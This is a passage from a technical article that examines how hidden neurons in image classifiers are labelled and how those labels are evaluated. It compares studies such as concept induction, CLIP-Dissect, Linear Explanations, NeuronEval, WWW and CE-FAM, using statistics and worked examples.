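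Sen Sarma and colleagues compare their 32 neurons with 19 for ADE20K, but the 32 had passed only the threshold test, while the 19 had also passed the significance test. On the threshold test alone, the counts are 32 for their study and 20 for ADE20K. After the significance test, they are 29 and 19. The improvement is still large, but the network, the images and one of the classes all changed, so it is unclear which change caused it.

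Other repetitions gave more mixed results. In *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler retrained the original network on the original ten scenes and confirmed the labels of 15 neurons. Two other sets of ten scenes gave 17 and 15 confirmed labels, and a set of 30 scenes gave 19. With 50 scenes, only 7 of the 64 neurons had a label that passed both tests.

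### What one activation of "snowy mountain" is worth

Neuron 0 of the SUN2012 network, labeled "snowy mountain", activates for 95% of target images and 52.57% of non-target images. A picture of a snowy mountain is therefore only 1.8 times as likely to activate it as a picture found with another label. The share of its activations that are correct depends on how common snowy mountains are.

If 100 of 1,000 images showed a snowy mountain, the neuron would be active on 95 of them and on about 473 of the other 900. Only 95 of the 568 activations, or 17%, would come from a snowy mountain. The 10% base rate is invented, as are the others in the table below.

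| Images with a snowy mountain (invented) | Share among images that activate the neuron | Share among images that do not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 17% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 64% | 9.5% |

A neuron's inactivity is much better evidence than its activity. If 10% of images show a snowy mountain, the chance that an image shows one rises to 17% when the neuron is active and falls to about 1% when it is inactive. A list of contributions leaves out inactive neurons, so it omits the stronger evidence.

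The table understates how reliable the labels are when activations are strong. On the reserved pictures, neuron 0 had a median activation of 5.99 for snowy mountains and 0.23 for everything else. Neurons near the top of a list are often strongly active, so the relevant error rate for them is how often pictures that don't match the label activate them strongly.

### Error margins

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) measured this for the ADE20K network. It counted the non-target images that activated each neuron at four cut-offs, from any activation to more than 60% of the neuron's highest, and called the result the label's error margin. The "central reservation" in the last row is the strip that divides the two directions of a highway.

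| Label | Target images, above 0 | Other images, above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | 88.8% | 28.2% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| buffet | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |

A higher cut-off removes most false activations, but it must also remove some true ones, and the paper gives target activation only for the lowest cut-off. The first study's figures suggest that many true activations can be lost. For the crosswalk neuron, 40% of the highest activation is 4.36, and more than half of the reserved crosswalk pictures fell below that. A cut-off that lets through 1.5% of other images would therefore miss most crosswalks.

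Dalal and colleagues also misread the margins. The 12.4% for "buffet" is the share of non-buffet images that activate the neuron above the 20% cut-off, but they take it to mean that at most about 12.4% of buffet detections at that cut-off are wrong. If 10 images in 1,000 showed a buffet, again an invented rate, and all 10 passed the cut-off, about 123 of the other 990 would pass it too. About 92% of the detections would then be wrong.

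The same study also measured the margins on 1,050 ADE20K pictures, after paid online workers had completed their object labels. At the lowest cut-off most margins shrank, and the one for "central reservation" fell from 85.0% to 44.9%. At higher cut-offs several grew. The margin for "crosswalk" at the 40% cut-off rose from 1.5% to 9.8%, perhaps because ADE20K has many streets without crosswalks. The paper reports 21 of its 33 margins at that cut-off as statistically confirmed, yet 8 of the 21 were higher on ADE20K than on the Google pictures. The error on one set of images can therefore exceed the margin measured on another.

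### Four neurons for "skyscraper"

Several neurons in the ADE20K network respond to skyscrapers. Neurons 22 and 54 are labeled "skyscraper", 63 is labeled "edifice and skyscraper", and 26 is labeled "skyscraper and river". Since 64 neurons can form about 2⁶⁴ groups, Dalal and colleagues tested only groups with related labels. They counted an image only if every neuron in the group was active.

| Neurons active together | Skyscraper images | Other images, above 0 | Other images, above 20% |
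|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% |
| 54 | 98.7% | 70.4% | 26.9% |
| 63 | 94.4% | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| 22, 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% | 7.9% |
| 22, 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% | 5.5% |
| 54, 63 | 96.1% | 37.1% | 5.6% |
| 22, 54, 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% |
| 22, 26, 54, 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% |

Requiring neurons 22, 54 and 63 to activate together nearly halves the false activations compared with neuron 22 alone, and reduces the share of skyscrapers detected by only 4 percentage points. Adding neuron 26 halves the false activations again, but the group then misses almost one in five skyscrapers.

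The three neurons make many of the same mistakes. If their false activations were independent, all three would be active on 20% of other images (0.549 × 0.704 × 0.516), but the observed figure is 29%. Above the 20% cut-off, independence would give 1.2%, compared with the observed 3.0%. Three "skyscraper" entries in a list are better evidence than one, but they are not three independent observations.

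Even activation of the full group is far from conclusive evidence of a skyscraper. If 10% of images showed a skyscraper, 17% of the images that activated neuron 22 would show one, compared with 41% of those that activated all four neurons. Only 3.0% of non-target ADE20K images activated the group, which would raise the 41% to 75% if the group still activated for 80.6% of skyscraper images.

### Rival labels for the same neuron

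A label can also pass the test without being the best description. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) compares concept induction with CLIP-Dissect and with GPT-4, a language model that received lists of the objects in positive and negative images. Twenty labels from concept induction reached 80% target activation, compared with 8 from CLIP-Dissect and 27 from GPT-4. The table gives target activation first and non-target activation second.

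| Neuron | Concept induction | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk: 89%, 29% | street scene: 92%, 30% |
| 6 | dishcloth and toaster: 16%, 39% | kitchen: 87%, 52% |
| 17 | stem: 31%, 32% | dining room: 94%, 46% |
| 49 | footboard and chain: 89%, 67% | bedroom: 96%, 36% |

The non-target figures are not strictly comparable, because each method's non-target pictures come from its own list of labels. Still, neurons 6 and 17 show that a neuron can have a simple description even when a proposed label fails. GPT-4 often proposed one of the ten scenes the network was trained to recognize, whereas concept induction used only the objects in those scenes.

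The test cannot distinguish between "crosswalk" and "street scene" as the label for neuron 1. The difference matters when the label is listed as a reason for the class "street". "Crosswalk" suggests that the network has detected something specific on the road, while "street scene" explains almost nothing.

### Pictures, cut-offs and inactive neurons

Using search engine images is a strength of the design because the researchers did not choose the pictures and the network has probably not seen them. But images count as targets based on the search term that returned them, which can be misleading. The crosswalk pictures that failed to activate neuron 1 were mostly computer-generated, unlike the photographs in ADE20K, and one showed mainly sky and a crossing sign.

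Non-target images can also show the target. Six neurons in the SUN2012 network, including neuron 0, have the label "snowy mountain". The reported percentages are consistent with counting the images found for all 63 other neurons as non-target images for neuron 0, which would include five sets of snowy mountains. Without those sets, neuron 0's non-target activation would fall from 53% to about 49%, so it would still be active on nearly half of the other images.

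Dalal and colleagues call the 80% threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and with 80 pictures per label, it is hard to tell whether a label close to the threshold meets it. Four of the SUN2012 labels scored exactly 80%. On the 20 reserved pictures, five of the 32 labels fell below 80%, but four of those five count among the 29 successes because they passed the significance test. Running 32 tests also makes it likely that a few labels passed by chance. Dividing the 5% significance limit by 32, a standard correction, would leave 26 labels.

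The significance test rejects some labels that pass the threshold. Akkamahadevi and colleagues found a neuron labelled "counter and bulletin board" that was active on 97.5% of target pictures and 96.9% of others, and the test rejected the label. However, a label passes if the neuron's activations merely tend to be higher on target pictures than on others. "Fence" passed in the SUN2012 study although its neuron was active on 78% of other pictures.

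A layer of 64 neurons in a ten-class classifier is also an easy case compared with ResNet-50, which has 2,048 neurons and 1,000 classes. The number of confirmed neurons fell to 7 with 50 scenes, which suggests that the method may do worse as the number of classes grows, although the added scenes also had few training images.

In the first study, 14 of the 64 neurons were not active on any image, so they need no label. Leaving them out raises the success rate from 19 of 64 to 19 of 50. The other 31 active neurons matter more, because their labels failed at least one of the two tests and the neurons can still raise or lower a class score.

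## Scoring a label on all images instead of the strongest few

Most of the false activations in the Kansas State tests were weak, and labelling programs make little use of weak activations. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much a network's output depends on weak activations.

### How much the strongest images matter

Oikarinen and Weng set the channels of a ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recorded how accuracy and loss changed on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. They expressed both changes as shares of the network's totals and averaged the two. Then they ranked the images by the channel's activation and calculated how much of its total effect, counting both helpful and harmful changes, came from the highest-ranked images.

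| Strongest images counted | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last block | Share of effect, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

MILAN, a network trained to describe neurons in words, uses 15 images per neuron, and CLIP-Dissect uses 100. In the last block, each of those 100 images contributes about ten times as much to the neuron's effect as an average image. But there are so few of them that 98% of the effect comes from images that had no influence on the neuron's label. Oikarinen and Weng describe the effect as spread "quite evenly" over all inputs. That fits the first layer better than the last, where the top tenth of the images accounts for 39% of the effect.

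These figures use zero as the baseline. If the baseline were the neuron's average, images that leave the neuron inactive would also have an effect, so the strongest images would probably account for an even smaller share.

The same problem affects a list of contributions for one picture. The last block has 2,048 neurons, each with its own top 100, the images out of 50,000 that activate it most strongly. An average picture is therefore in the top 100 of only about four neurons (2,048 × 100 / 50,000). The other 2,044 or so got their labels entirely from pictures that activated them more strongly. A list favours strongly active neurons, so the neurons in it are more likely than average to have the picture in their top 100, but the list doesn't show which ones do.

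### A weighted sum of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, with weights chosen so that the sum predicts the neuron's activation on every image. For example, a neuron's explanation might be 2.0 × snow + 0.7 × dog (invented weights). For a picture with a 0.95 probability of showing a dog and a 0.02 probability of showing snow, the predicted activation is 0.04 + 0.67, or about 0.7, while the label "snow" alone would predict an activation near zero.

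To find the weights, the method needs an estimate of how likely each concept is to be present in each image. One version uses the dataset's class names and broader categories such as "dog" or "bird". The other uses SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. SigLIP gives each word its own probability, so "dog" and "pet" can both score highly on the same picture, as they cannot in CLIP-Dissect. The search then has three steps:

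1. Fit weights for all 8,438 candidate concepts at once on 70% of the images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
2. Starting from an empty explanation, try the ten concepts with the largest weights and add the one that improves the prediction most.
3. Repeat until no concept raises the correlation with the real activations by more than 0.02, or until the explanation has ten concepts.

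For the last block of ResNet-50, the SigLIP version needed an average of 4.7 concepts per neuron. One concept is often too few. For example, the strongest images for neuron 136 show snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dogs and similar animals. The older methods' labels cover only the snow. If neuron 136 contributes to the score for a dog on a lawn, the label "snow" will make it look as if the classifier has mistaken the grass for snow, when the neuron may be responding to the dog.

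The explanations describe activations after the ReLU, so a concept that pushes a neuron below zero looks the same as one that has no effect on it. The search also tries the largest positive weights first, so it is unlikely to pick a concept that lowers the activation.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the explanations by simulation. They used a second SigLIP model to estimate which concepts were present in 10,000 images not used in the search, then used each explanation to convert those estimates into predicted activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

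| Method | ResNet-50, objects | ResNet-18, scenes | ViT-B/16, objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.16 | – |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.20 | – |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Linear Explanations, class names | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Oikarinen and Weng had used SigLIP both to propose and to evaluate the labels in the last row, so they repeated the test using CLIP for the evaluation. On ResNet-50, the SigLIP version's score fell from 0.38 to 0.30, while CLIP-Dissect's fell from 0.19 to 0.17. About a third of the SigLIP version's lead therefore came from using related models for both steps.

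Even the best score is low. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation, and CLIP-Dissect's 0.19 for less than 4%. A stricter test puts the simulated activations into the network in place of the real ones and measures how much the loss changes:

ablation score = 1 − (total change in loss with simulated activations) / (total change in loss with the neuron's average)

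An explanation scores 1 if the network's behavior is unchanged, and 0 if it does no better than always substituting the neuron's average activation. The SigLIP version scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02, so the best available description of a neuron removed only about 7% of the error caused by using the average.

Oikarinen and Weng list three possible causes: poor explanations, a poor simulator, and neurons that have no simple description. They suspect that the last accounts for much of the problem, but the scores don't show which cause is responsible. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, raise the same problem for language model features, where a low score may reflect a bad label or a feature that no label would fit.

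### Recall, precision and the "pets" neuron

Correlation is one of many scores in use, and a label that does well on one may do badly on another. Oikarinen and colleagues built a framework, NeuronEval, that puts 19 published evaluation methods into the same form. Each method compares two lists, each with one entry per image. The first holds the neuron's activations, and the second records whether each image shows the concept. The methods differ in where they get these values and in the formula they use to compare them.

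Three of the formulas treat the neuron as either active or inactive on an image:

- recall = (active images that show the concept) / (all active images)
- precision = (active images that show the concept) / (all images that show the concept)
- IoU = (active images that show the concept) / (images that are active, show the concept, or both)

The terms precision and recall can cause confusion because they depend on which list counts as the prediction. Here the label predicts the neuron, but in the bootstrap study by Yan, Oikarinen and Weng the neuron predicts the concept, so their recall is called precision here.

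If a neuron is active on pictures of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo, its correct label is "pet".

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Dog" fits two of the three active pictures, so its recall is 0.67. Both dog pictures activate the neuron, so the label's precision is 1. "Animal" fits all three active pictures but also three inactive ones, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5. "Pet" ties on recall with "animal", which is too general, and on precision with "dog" and "cat", which are too specific. Only IoU scores "pet" above all the other labels.

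In many familiar labelling errors, the label is either too specific or too general. The label "snow" is too specific for a polysemantic neuron that responds to either dogs or snow, and "bird" is too general for a neuron that responds only to flying birds.

### Two tests for a score

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests that any scoring formula should pass. Both tests start with a concept that fits the neuron, then introduce errors into the record of which images show it.

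The missing-labels test removes the concept's label from a random half of the images that show it, as if the label had become too specific. The extra-labels test keeps all the correct labels and adds the label to about as many random images that don't show the concept, as if it had become too general. To pass either test, the score must fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons. The tests cover real neurons in vision and language models, and simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly.

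The table shows some of the results as the share of neurons whose score fell, first for real neurons and then for ideal ones.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99%, 100% | 100%, 100% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99%, 100% | 99%, 100% | passes |
| AUPRC | 96%, 100% | 99%, 100% | passes |
| F1 | 94%, 100% | 100%, 100% | passes |
| IoU | 94%, 100% | 100%, 100% | passes |
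| Recall | 99%, 100% | 0%, 0% | fails |
| Precision | 46%, 0% | 100%, 100% | fails |
| AUC | 95%, 100% | 59%, 60% | fails |
| Accuracy | 24%, 60% | 70%, 70% | fails |

Of the 18 scores, only the first five in the table passed. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all possible cut-offs. Eleven scores failed, and two were inconclusive. One of the inconclusive scores, WPMI, passed or failed depending on its settings. It is related to the formula CLIP-Dissect uses to choose its labels.

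Rare concepts cause most of the failures. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images and a neuron is active on exactly those 50, deleting half of the concept's labels leaves 25 images where the labels no longer match the neuron's activity. Accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.95% because it includes the 49,950 images with neither the concept nor an active neuron. IoU ignores those images and drops from 1 to 0.5.

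Passing both tests doesn't prove that a score is good. A drop of only 0.001 is enough to pass, and a random half of the dog pictures is not a real concept like "poodle". Oikarinen and colleagues partly addressed the second problem by repeating the extra-labels test with real broader categories, and the results hardly changed.

They also tested the scores on neurons whose correct labels they knew, such as the final units of a classifier. A good score should rank every correct pair of neuron and label above every incorrect one. On a scale from about 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, F1 and IoU both 0.81, precision 0.80, and recall 0.67. Precision probably did so well because most of the wrong labels described something unrelated, and such labels get low precision, but it fails on labels that are nearly right.

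Correlation seems the best choice overall. It does not need a cut-off between active and inactive, and unlike cosine similarity, it does not change if you add a constant to every activation. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that cosine similarity depends heavily on a neuron's average activation.

### Why common tests favour the wrong labels

The usual way to check a label is to show people the images that activate the neuron most and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, because the raters never see images that leave the neuron inactive. A label that fits every image would get a perfect score, and "animal" would not be marked down for the bears and flamingos that don't activate the neuron. Crowdworkers rated CLIP-Dissect's labels in this kind of test, so their ratings are weak evidence on whether the labels were too general.

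Adding a few random images to the strongest ones may not be enough to test a label. Some studies, mostly of language models, use half top examples and half random ones. With 25 of each, correlation failed the extra-labels test, although it passes on a plain random sample. A rare concept appears in very few of the 25 random images, so they seldom expose a label that is too general.

Tests on generated images have the opposite bias. To test "dog" on the pets neuron, a researcher generates pictures of dogs and compares the activations with those for other pictures. The dogs activate the neuron, so the label scores well. The researcher doesn't generate cats, and any that happen to be among the comparison pictures lower the score only a little. The test records which pictures were meant to show dogs, but not everything else that activates the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that such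 evaluations can only use scores that fail the missing-labels test. LINE's strongest result came from such a test, as did much of the evidence for Contrastive Semantic Projection.

The Kansas State group's target activation is also precision, which explains why "crosswalk" and "street scene" could both pass as labels for the same neuron. A neuron that responds to streets in general will still activate for almost every crosswalk picture.

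A label would be harder to fault if it passed both a rating of top images and a test on generated images, because the two tests are biased in opposite directions. Together they would still miss what the neuron does at moderate activations, where neuron 136 responds to dogs.

### Paying people to look beyond the top images

Calculating a correlation properly requires someone to judge, for each image, whether the concept is present. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate that judging 50,000 images for a single neuron and label costs about $600. They found two ways to reduce this cost.

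The first is to choose the images better. If a concept is rare, a random sample will contain few examples of it. An image's contribution to the correlation depends on how far the neuron's activation and the concept's presence are from their averages, so the method samples images in proportion to the product of these two distances. Nobody knows in advance which images show the concept, so the method uses SigLIP to estimate this and draws a fifth of the sample uniformly in case the estimate is bad. It then weights each image to correct for its chance of being selected. This cuts the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

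The second improvement deals with careless or mistaken answers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. The method starts with a prior probability that the concept is present and updates it with Bayes' rule. Suppose that the prior is 5% and two of three workers say that the concept is there. Then the probability is

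0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 / (0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 + 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77) ≈ 0.15

A majority vote would have counted the concept as present. Three votes out of three raise the probability to 66%. The prior can be the same 5% for every image, or SigLIP's estimate for each one. If SigLIP had put the chance at 60%, two votes out of three would raise it to 83%.

Together, the two changes cut the cost by a factor of about 40. The main study compared five labelling methods on 100 random neurons in the last block of ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of ViT-B/16. Three workers judged 180 images for each neuron-label pair. Evaluating the 1,000 pairs cost $2,160.

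Besides CLIP-Dissect, the study included Linear Explanations, limited to one concept so that every method gave a single label. INVERT chooses the concept whose images most consistently activate the neuron more strongly than other images do. Describe-and-Dissect is Bai and colleagues' captioning program. In MAIA, a language model writes and runs code to test its guesses about a neuron. The table gives the average correlations, first with the fixed 5% prior and then with SigLIP's estimates as the prior.

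| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, fixed prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, this is likely because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. The two methods that rely on language models did no better than the simpler ones, partly because they describe the strongest images in too much detail, which makes their labels too specific.

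The size of the lead is less certain. SigLIP helped choose the labels of Linear Explanations, so using it as the prior favors that method. With the fixed prior, the lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant for either network, and on ViT-B/16 it almost disappeared. The ratings were also noisy. Agreement between workers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B/16. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 when they did the same kind of rating in a trial.

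Noise can't fully explain the low scores. In an automatic version of the test, with SigLIP as the only judge, Linear Explanations scored 0.24 on ResNet-50 with one concept per neuron and 0.38 with the longer explanations. Most of its improvement over CLIP-Dissect's 0.19 therefore came from using more concepts, not from choosing a better single one. Short labels make a list of contributions readable, but for ResNet-50 they are also a large part of why the scores are low. On ViT-B/16, using one concept lowered the score only from 0.35 to 0.30, because the full explanations had fewer than two concepts per neuron on average. Some ViT-B/16 neurons were easy to describe, including one that seems to respond only to mountain goats and ibexes.

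### Do sparse autoencoder features fit concepts better?

If many neurons have no short description, replacing them with SAE features might help. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested how well such features match concepts that people had marked in photographs. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2, another image model. The photographs came from CUB, a bird dataset with 312 attributes such as bill shape and belly pattern, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object.

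The study did not use generated labels. For each marked concept, it searched for the feature with the highest F1 score, treating a feature as active whenever its value was above zero. It also tried small groups of features:

1. Choose the feature that best fits the images showing the concept.
2. Set aside the images that this feature covers, and choose the feature that best fits the rest.
3. Count the concept as detected if any chosen feature is active, and stop when another feature no longer improves F1.

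Groups of up to three features matched the concepts better than single features in all four types of SAE. When groups could have up to 20 features, half of the bird attributes had groups of five or fewer, and a few had groups of more than ten. So an SAE often spreads one human concept over several features, and a list of contributions would then split the concept's effect over several entries.

The grouping rule fixes only some of these splits. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly" split into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. Their rule counts the concept as detected when either feature is active, so a striped wing would count as a striped belly. Detecting a striped belly would require both features to be active at once.

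A match on ordinary photographs may also come from things that tend to appear together. One feature matched to "sports ball" had four tennis scenes as its strongest images, and one of them had no visible ball. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. A bird's plain breast became spotted, for example, or an umbrella disappeared from a street. After checking, they kept 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Their score is

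(average change in the features for the added concept) − (average change in the features for the removed concept)

A group of features counts as 1 if any of them is active and 0 otherwise. As an invented example, if the "spotted" features switched on in 60% of pairs and the "plain" features switched off in 50%, the score would be 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1 out of a possible 2. The scene pairs only remove objects, so the maximum score for those pairs is 1.

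The two kinds of evidence sometimes conflicted. In one common type of SAE, trained on CLIP's outputs for birds, the match with marked attributes kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the score on edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. On scenes, three of the four types eventually got worse on edited pairs as they grew, but not on ordinary photographs. The decline was milder with DINOv2. A larger SAE has more features to choose from, so a lucky match is more likely. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, but the results on edited pairs suggest that some misleading matches remain. The researchers recommend SAEs of moderate size.

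The matched features also switched on or off when the editing was supposed to leave their attributes alone. This happened 21% of the time for bird attributes and 12% for objects in scenes. Klotz and colleagues call this drift low, but 21% seems high if a feature is to be read as evidence for one attribute. Image editing errors may explain some of the changes, since the researchers rejected about 11% of a sample of bird pairs when they rechecked pairs that had passed the automatic filter.

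The study cannot show whether SAE features are more reliable than neurons, because it never scored the original neurons. Trained SAEs scored clearly higher than untrained SAEs and random activations, but well below classifiers trained directly on the marked concepts. CLIP's outputs therefore contain more information about these concepts than any small group of SAE features captures.

### A good label score and the sign of a contribution

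All of these scores evaluate input-based labels. They compare a concept with a neuron's activations and don't use the weights that connect the neuron to a class. Two neurons could be active on the same dog pictures to the same degree, and "dog" would correlate perfectly with both. If one has a weight of +0.8 for "ski resort" and the other −0.8, the first raises that class's logit whenever a dog appears and the second lowers it by the same amount.

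Subtracting the average from every activation also leaves the correlation unchanged. In the goldfinch example, that subtraction turned the contribution of "bird feeder" from positive to negative, but the label's score would have been the same before and after.

Oikarinen and Weng's ablation score uses the network's output, but it measures only the size of the change in loss when simulated activations replace real ones. A neuron that supports the correct class and one that counts against it can both score 1.

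## Several neurons labelled "fish" and what they share

If "fish" appears three times in the list of contributions for one picture, the network may have three separate pieces of evidence for a fish, one piece stored three times, or three different things that the labelling program could not tell apart. Label scores don't show which is true, because each score evaluates only one neuron.

### How WWW labels and ranks neurons

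The "fish" example comes from a comparison of two explanation methods. The older one, *WWW* (Ahn, Kim and Kim, 2024), labels neurons, ranks them by importance for a prediction and shows where in the picture each one responds. It is named after the questions "what", "where" and "why".

To label a neuron, WWW takes the 40 images that activate it most and uses CLIP to score every candidate word:

score = average over the images of [similarity to "a photo of a fish" − similarity to "a photo of"]

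The subtraction removes similarity that comes from the phrase rather than the word. WWW then keeps every word that scores more than 95% of the highest score. If "fish" scored 0.100, "fin" 0.096 and "water" 0.080, the neuron would get the labels "fish" and "fin". The rule doesn't compare neurons with each other, so any number of them can get the same word. CLIP-Dissect at least lowers the score of words that fit many neurons in a layer.

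For the ranking, WWW computes

importance = | activation × gradient |

where the gradient is the rate at which the class score changes with the activation. In the final layer, the gradient of a logit is simply the weight, so the importance is the size of the neuron's contribution without its sign. A neuron that lowered the logit by 2 ranks as high as one that raised it by 2. The heat map has the same defect. It adds up the neurons' activation grids in proportion to importance, so a region that counted against the class can look like evidence for it.

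### The Shapley value

Ahn and colleagues describe their importance score as an approximation of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Applied to neurons, the rule starts with all of them switched off and switches them on one at a time. Each neuron gets credit for the change in the result when its turn comes. Since that change can depend on which neurons are already on, the Shapley value is the average over every possible order:

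Shapley value of neuron i = average over all orders of [V(earlier neurons and i) − V(earlier neurons)]

V is the result being measured, such as a class score or the network's accuracy. Two interchangeable neurons get equal credit, a neuron that never changes V gets none, and all the credits add up to the difference in V between the full network and one with every neuron off.

Switching on a neuron always adds its weight times its activation to a final-layer logit, regardless of the order in which neurons are switched on, so its Shapley value equals this contribution. In earlier layers the order can matter a great deal, but WWW's formula uses only the complete network.

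Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated the Shapley values of all 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They could not try every order of the filters, so they sampled orders at random and concentrated the sampling on filters that might be among the most important. They switched a filter off by fixing it at its average output. Switching off the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and switching off the top 20 cut it to 8%. Switching off 20 filters picked at random made no difference.

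### The tench picture

Kuroki and Yamasaki applied WWW and their own method, CE-FAM, to ResNet-50's classification of a picture of a tench, a freshwater fish. WWW labelled several neurons "fish", and their activation maps covered similar regions. Kuroki and Yamasaki took this as a sign that a method should link one concept to several neurons jointly.

The example supports that conclusion only weakly. It is one picture, with no test of whether the neurons did the same job. Similar regions are also to be expected, because each cell of ResNet-50's 7 by 7 grids covers a 32 by 32 pixel square of a standard input. On a fish that spans a few cells, a neuron for fins and a neuron for scales could easily produce the same map.

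Several neurons may share the label "fish" partly because the candidate words seem to have come from Broden, which has few names of species. Ahn and colleagues also explained a tench picture with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but their method, WWW, chose labels from about 80,000 nouns in WordNet, a database of English words. It labelled the most important neuron, number 30, "tench". In the final-layer test that Oikarinen and Weng used for CLIP-Dissect, WWW found the exact name for 95.5% of units when it chose from the class names, 64.5% with WordNet and 9.1% with Broden.

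With a longer list, the main reason given for the class "tench" could be "tench", which is as uninformative as "street scene" was for the class "street".

### One concept, many neurons

CE-FAM avoids repeated labels by starting from the concept instead of the neuron. For ResNet-50 and the concept "fish", it works like this:

1. Average the channels at the end of each of the network's four main stages, which gives 3,840 numbers per image.
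2. Train a small extra network to turn these numbers into CLIP's vector for the same image. The classifier itself stays unchanged.
3. Compare the result with CLIP's vector for "a photo of a fish". The similarity is the concept score.
4. Calculate how strongly the concept score depends on each channel, and use these gradients as weights to combine the channels' grids into one map of where the fish is.
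5. Rank the channels in a stage by weight times activation, mask the top 20 or so one after another, and record how far the probability of "tench" falls as the masking proceeds.

Step 5 gives the concept's contribution, which is negative if masking raises the probability. CE-FAM runs the same masking test on the concept score in every stage and uses the stage where the score falls most. The tench explanation then has a single entry for "fish", and masking that entry's channels had a large effect on the classification.

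Kuroki and Yamasaki checked the maps against Broden's hand-drawn outlines, because the contributions have no right answer to check against. They scored each map on a scale where 0 is no better than a random region and 1 is ideal, and counted a score above 0.5 as a hit. The table gives the share of hits for ResNet-50.

| Method | Objects | Parts | Colours | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.5% | 11.3% | 27.0% | 19.8% |
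| WWW | 15.4% | 5.2% | 18.5% | 6.3% |
| CE-FAM | 43.6% | 18.5% | 11.4% | 25.5% |

Combining neurons doubled the hits for objects, the group that would include "fish". It did worse than single neurons for colours, probably because a few channels are enough to represent a colour and the others add noise. These figures overstate the performance of all three methods, since each could offer four maps and only the best one counted. When only each method's first choice counted, the average over the four groups fell from 24.7% to 14.9% for CE-FAM, from 19.9% to 10.5% for CLIP-Dissect and from 11.4% to 4.8% for WWW.

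In CE-FAM, the top 20 channels for "fish" and the top 20 for "fin" may overlap, in which case adding their contributions would count some effects twice. Masking replaces each channel's activation with the average over all channels in that stage, rather than with zero or the channel's own average. A single "fish" entry also does not show whether its 20 channels are copies of one detector or detect 20 different clues.

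### Why a label repeats

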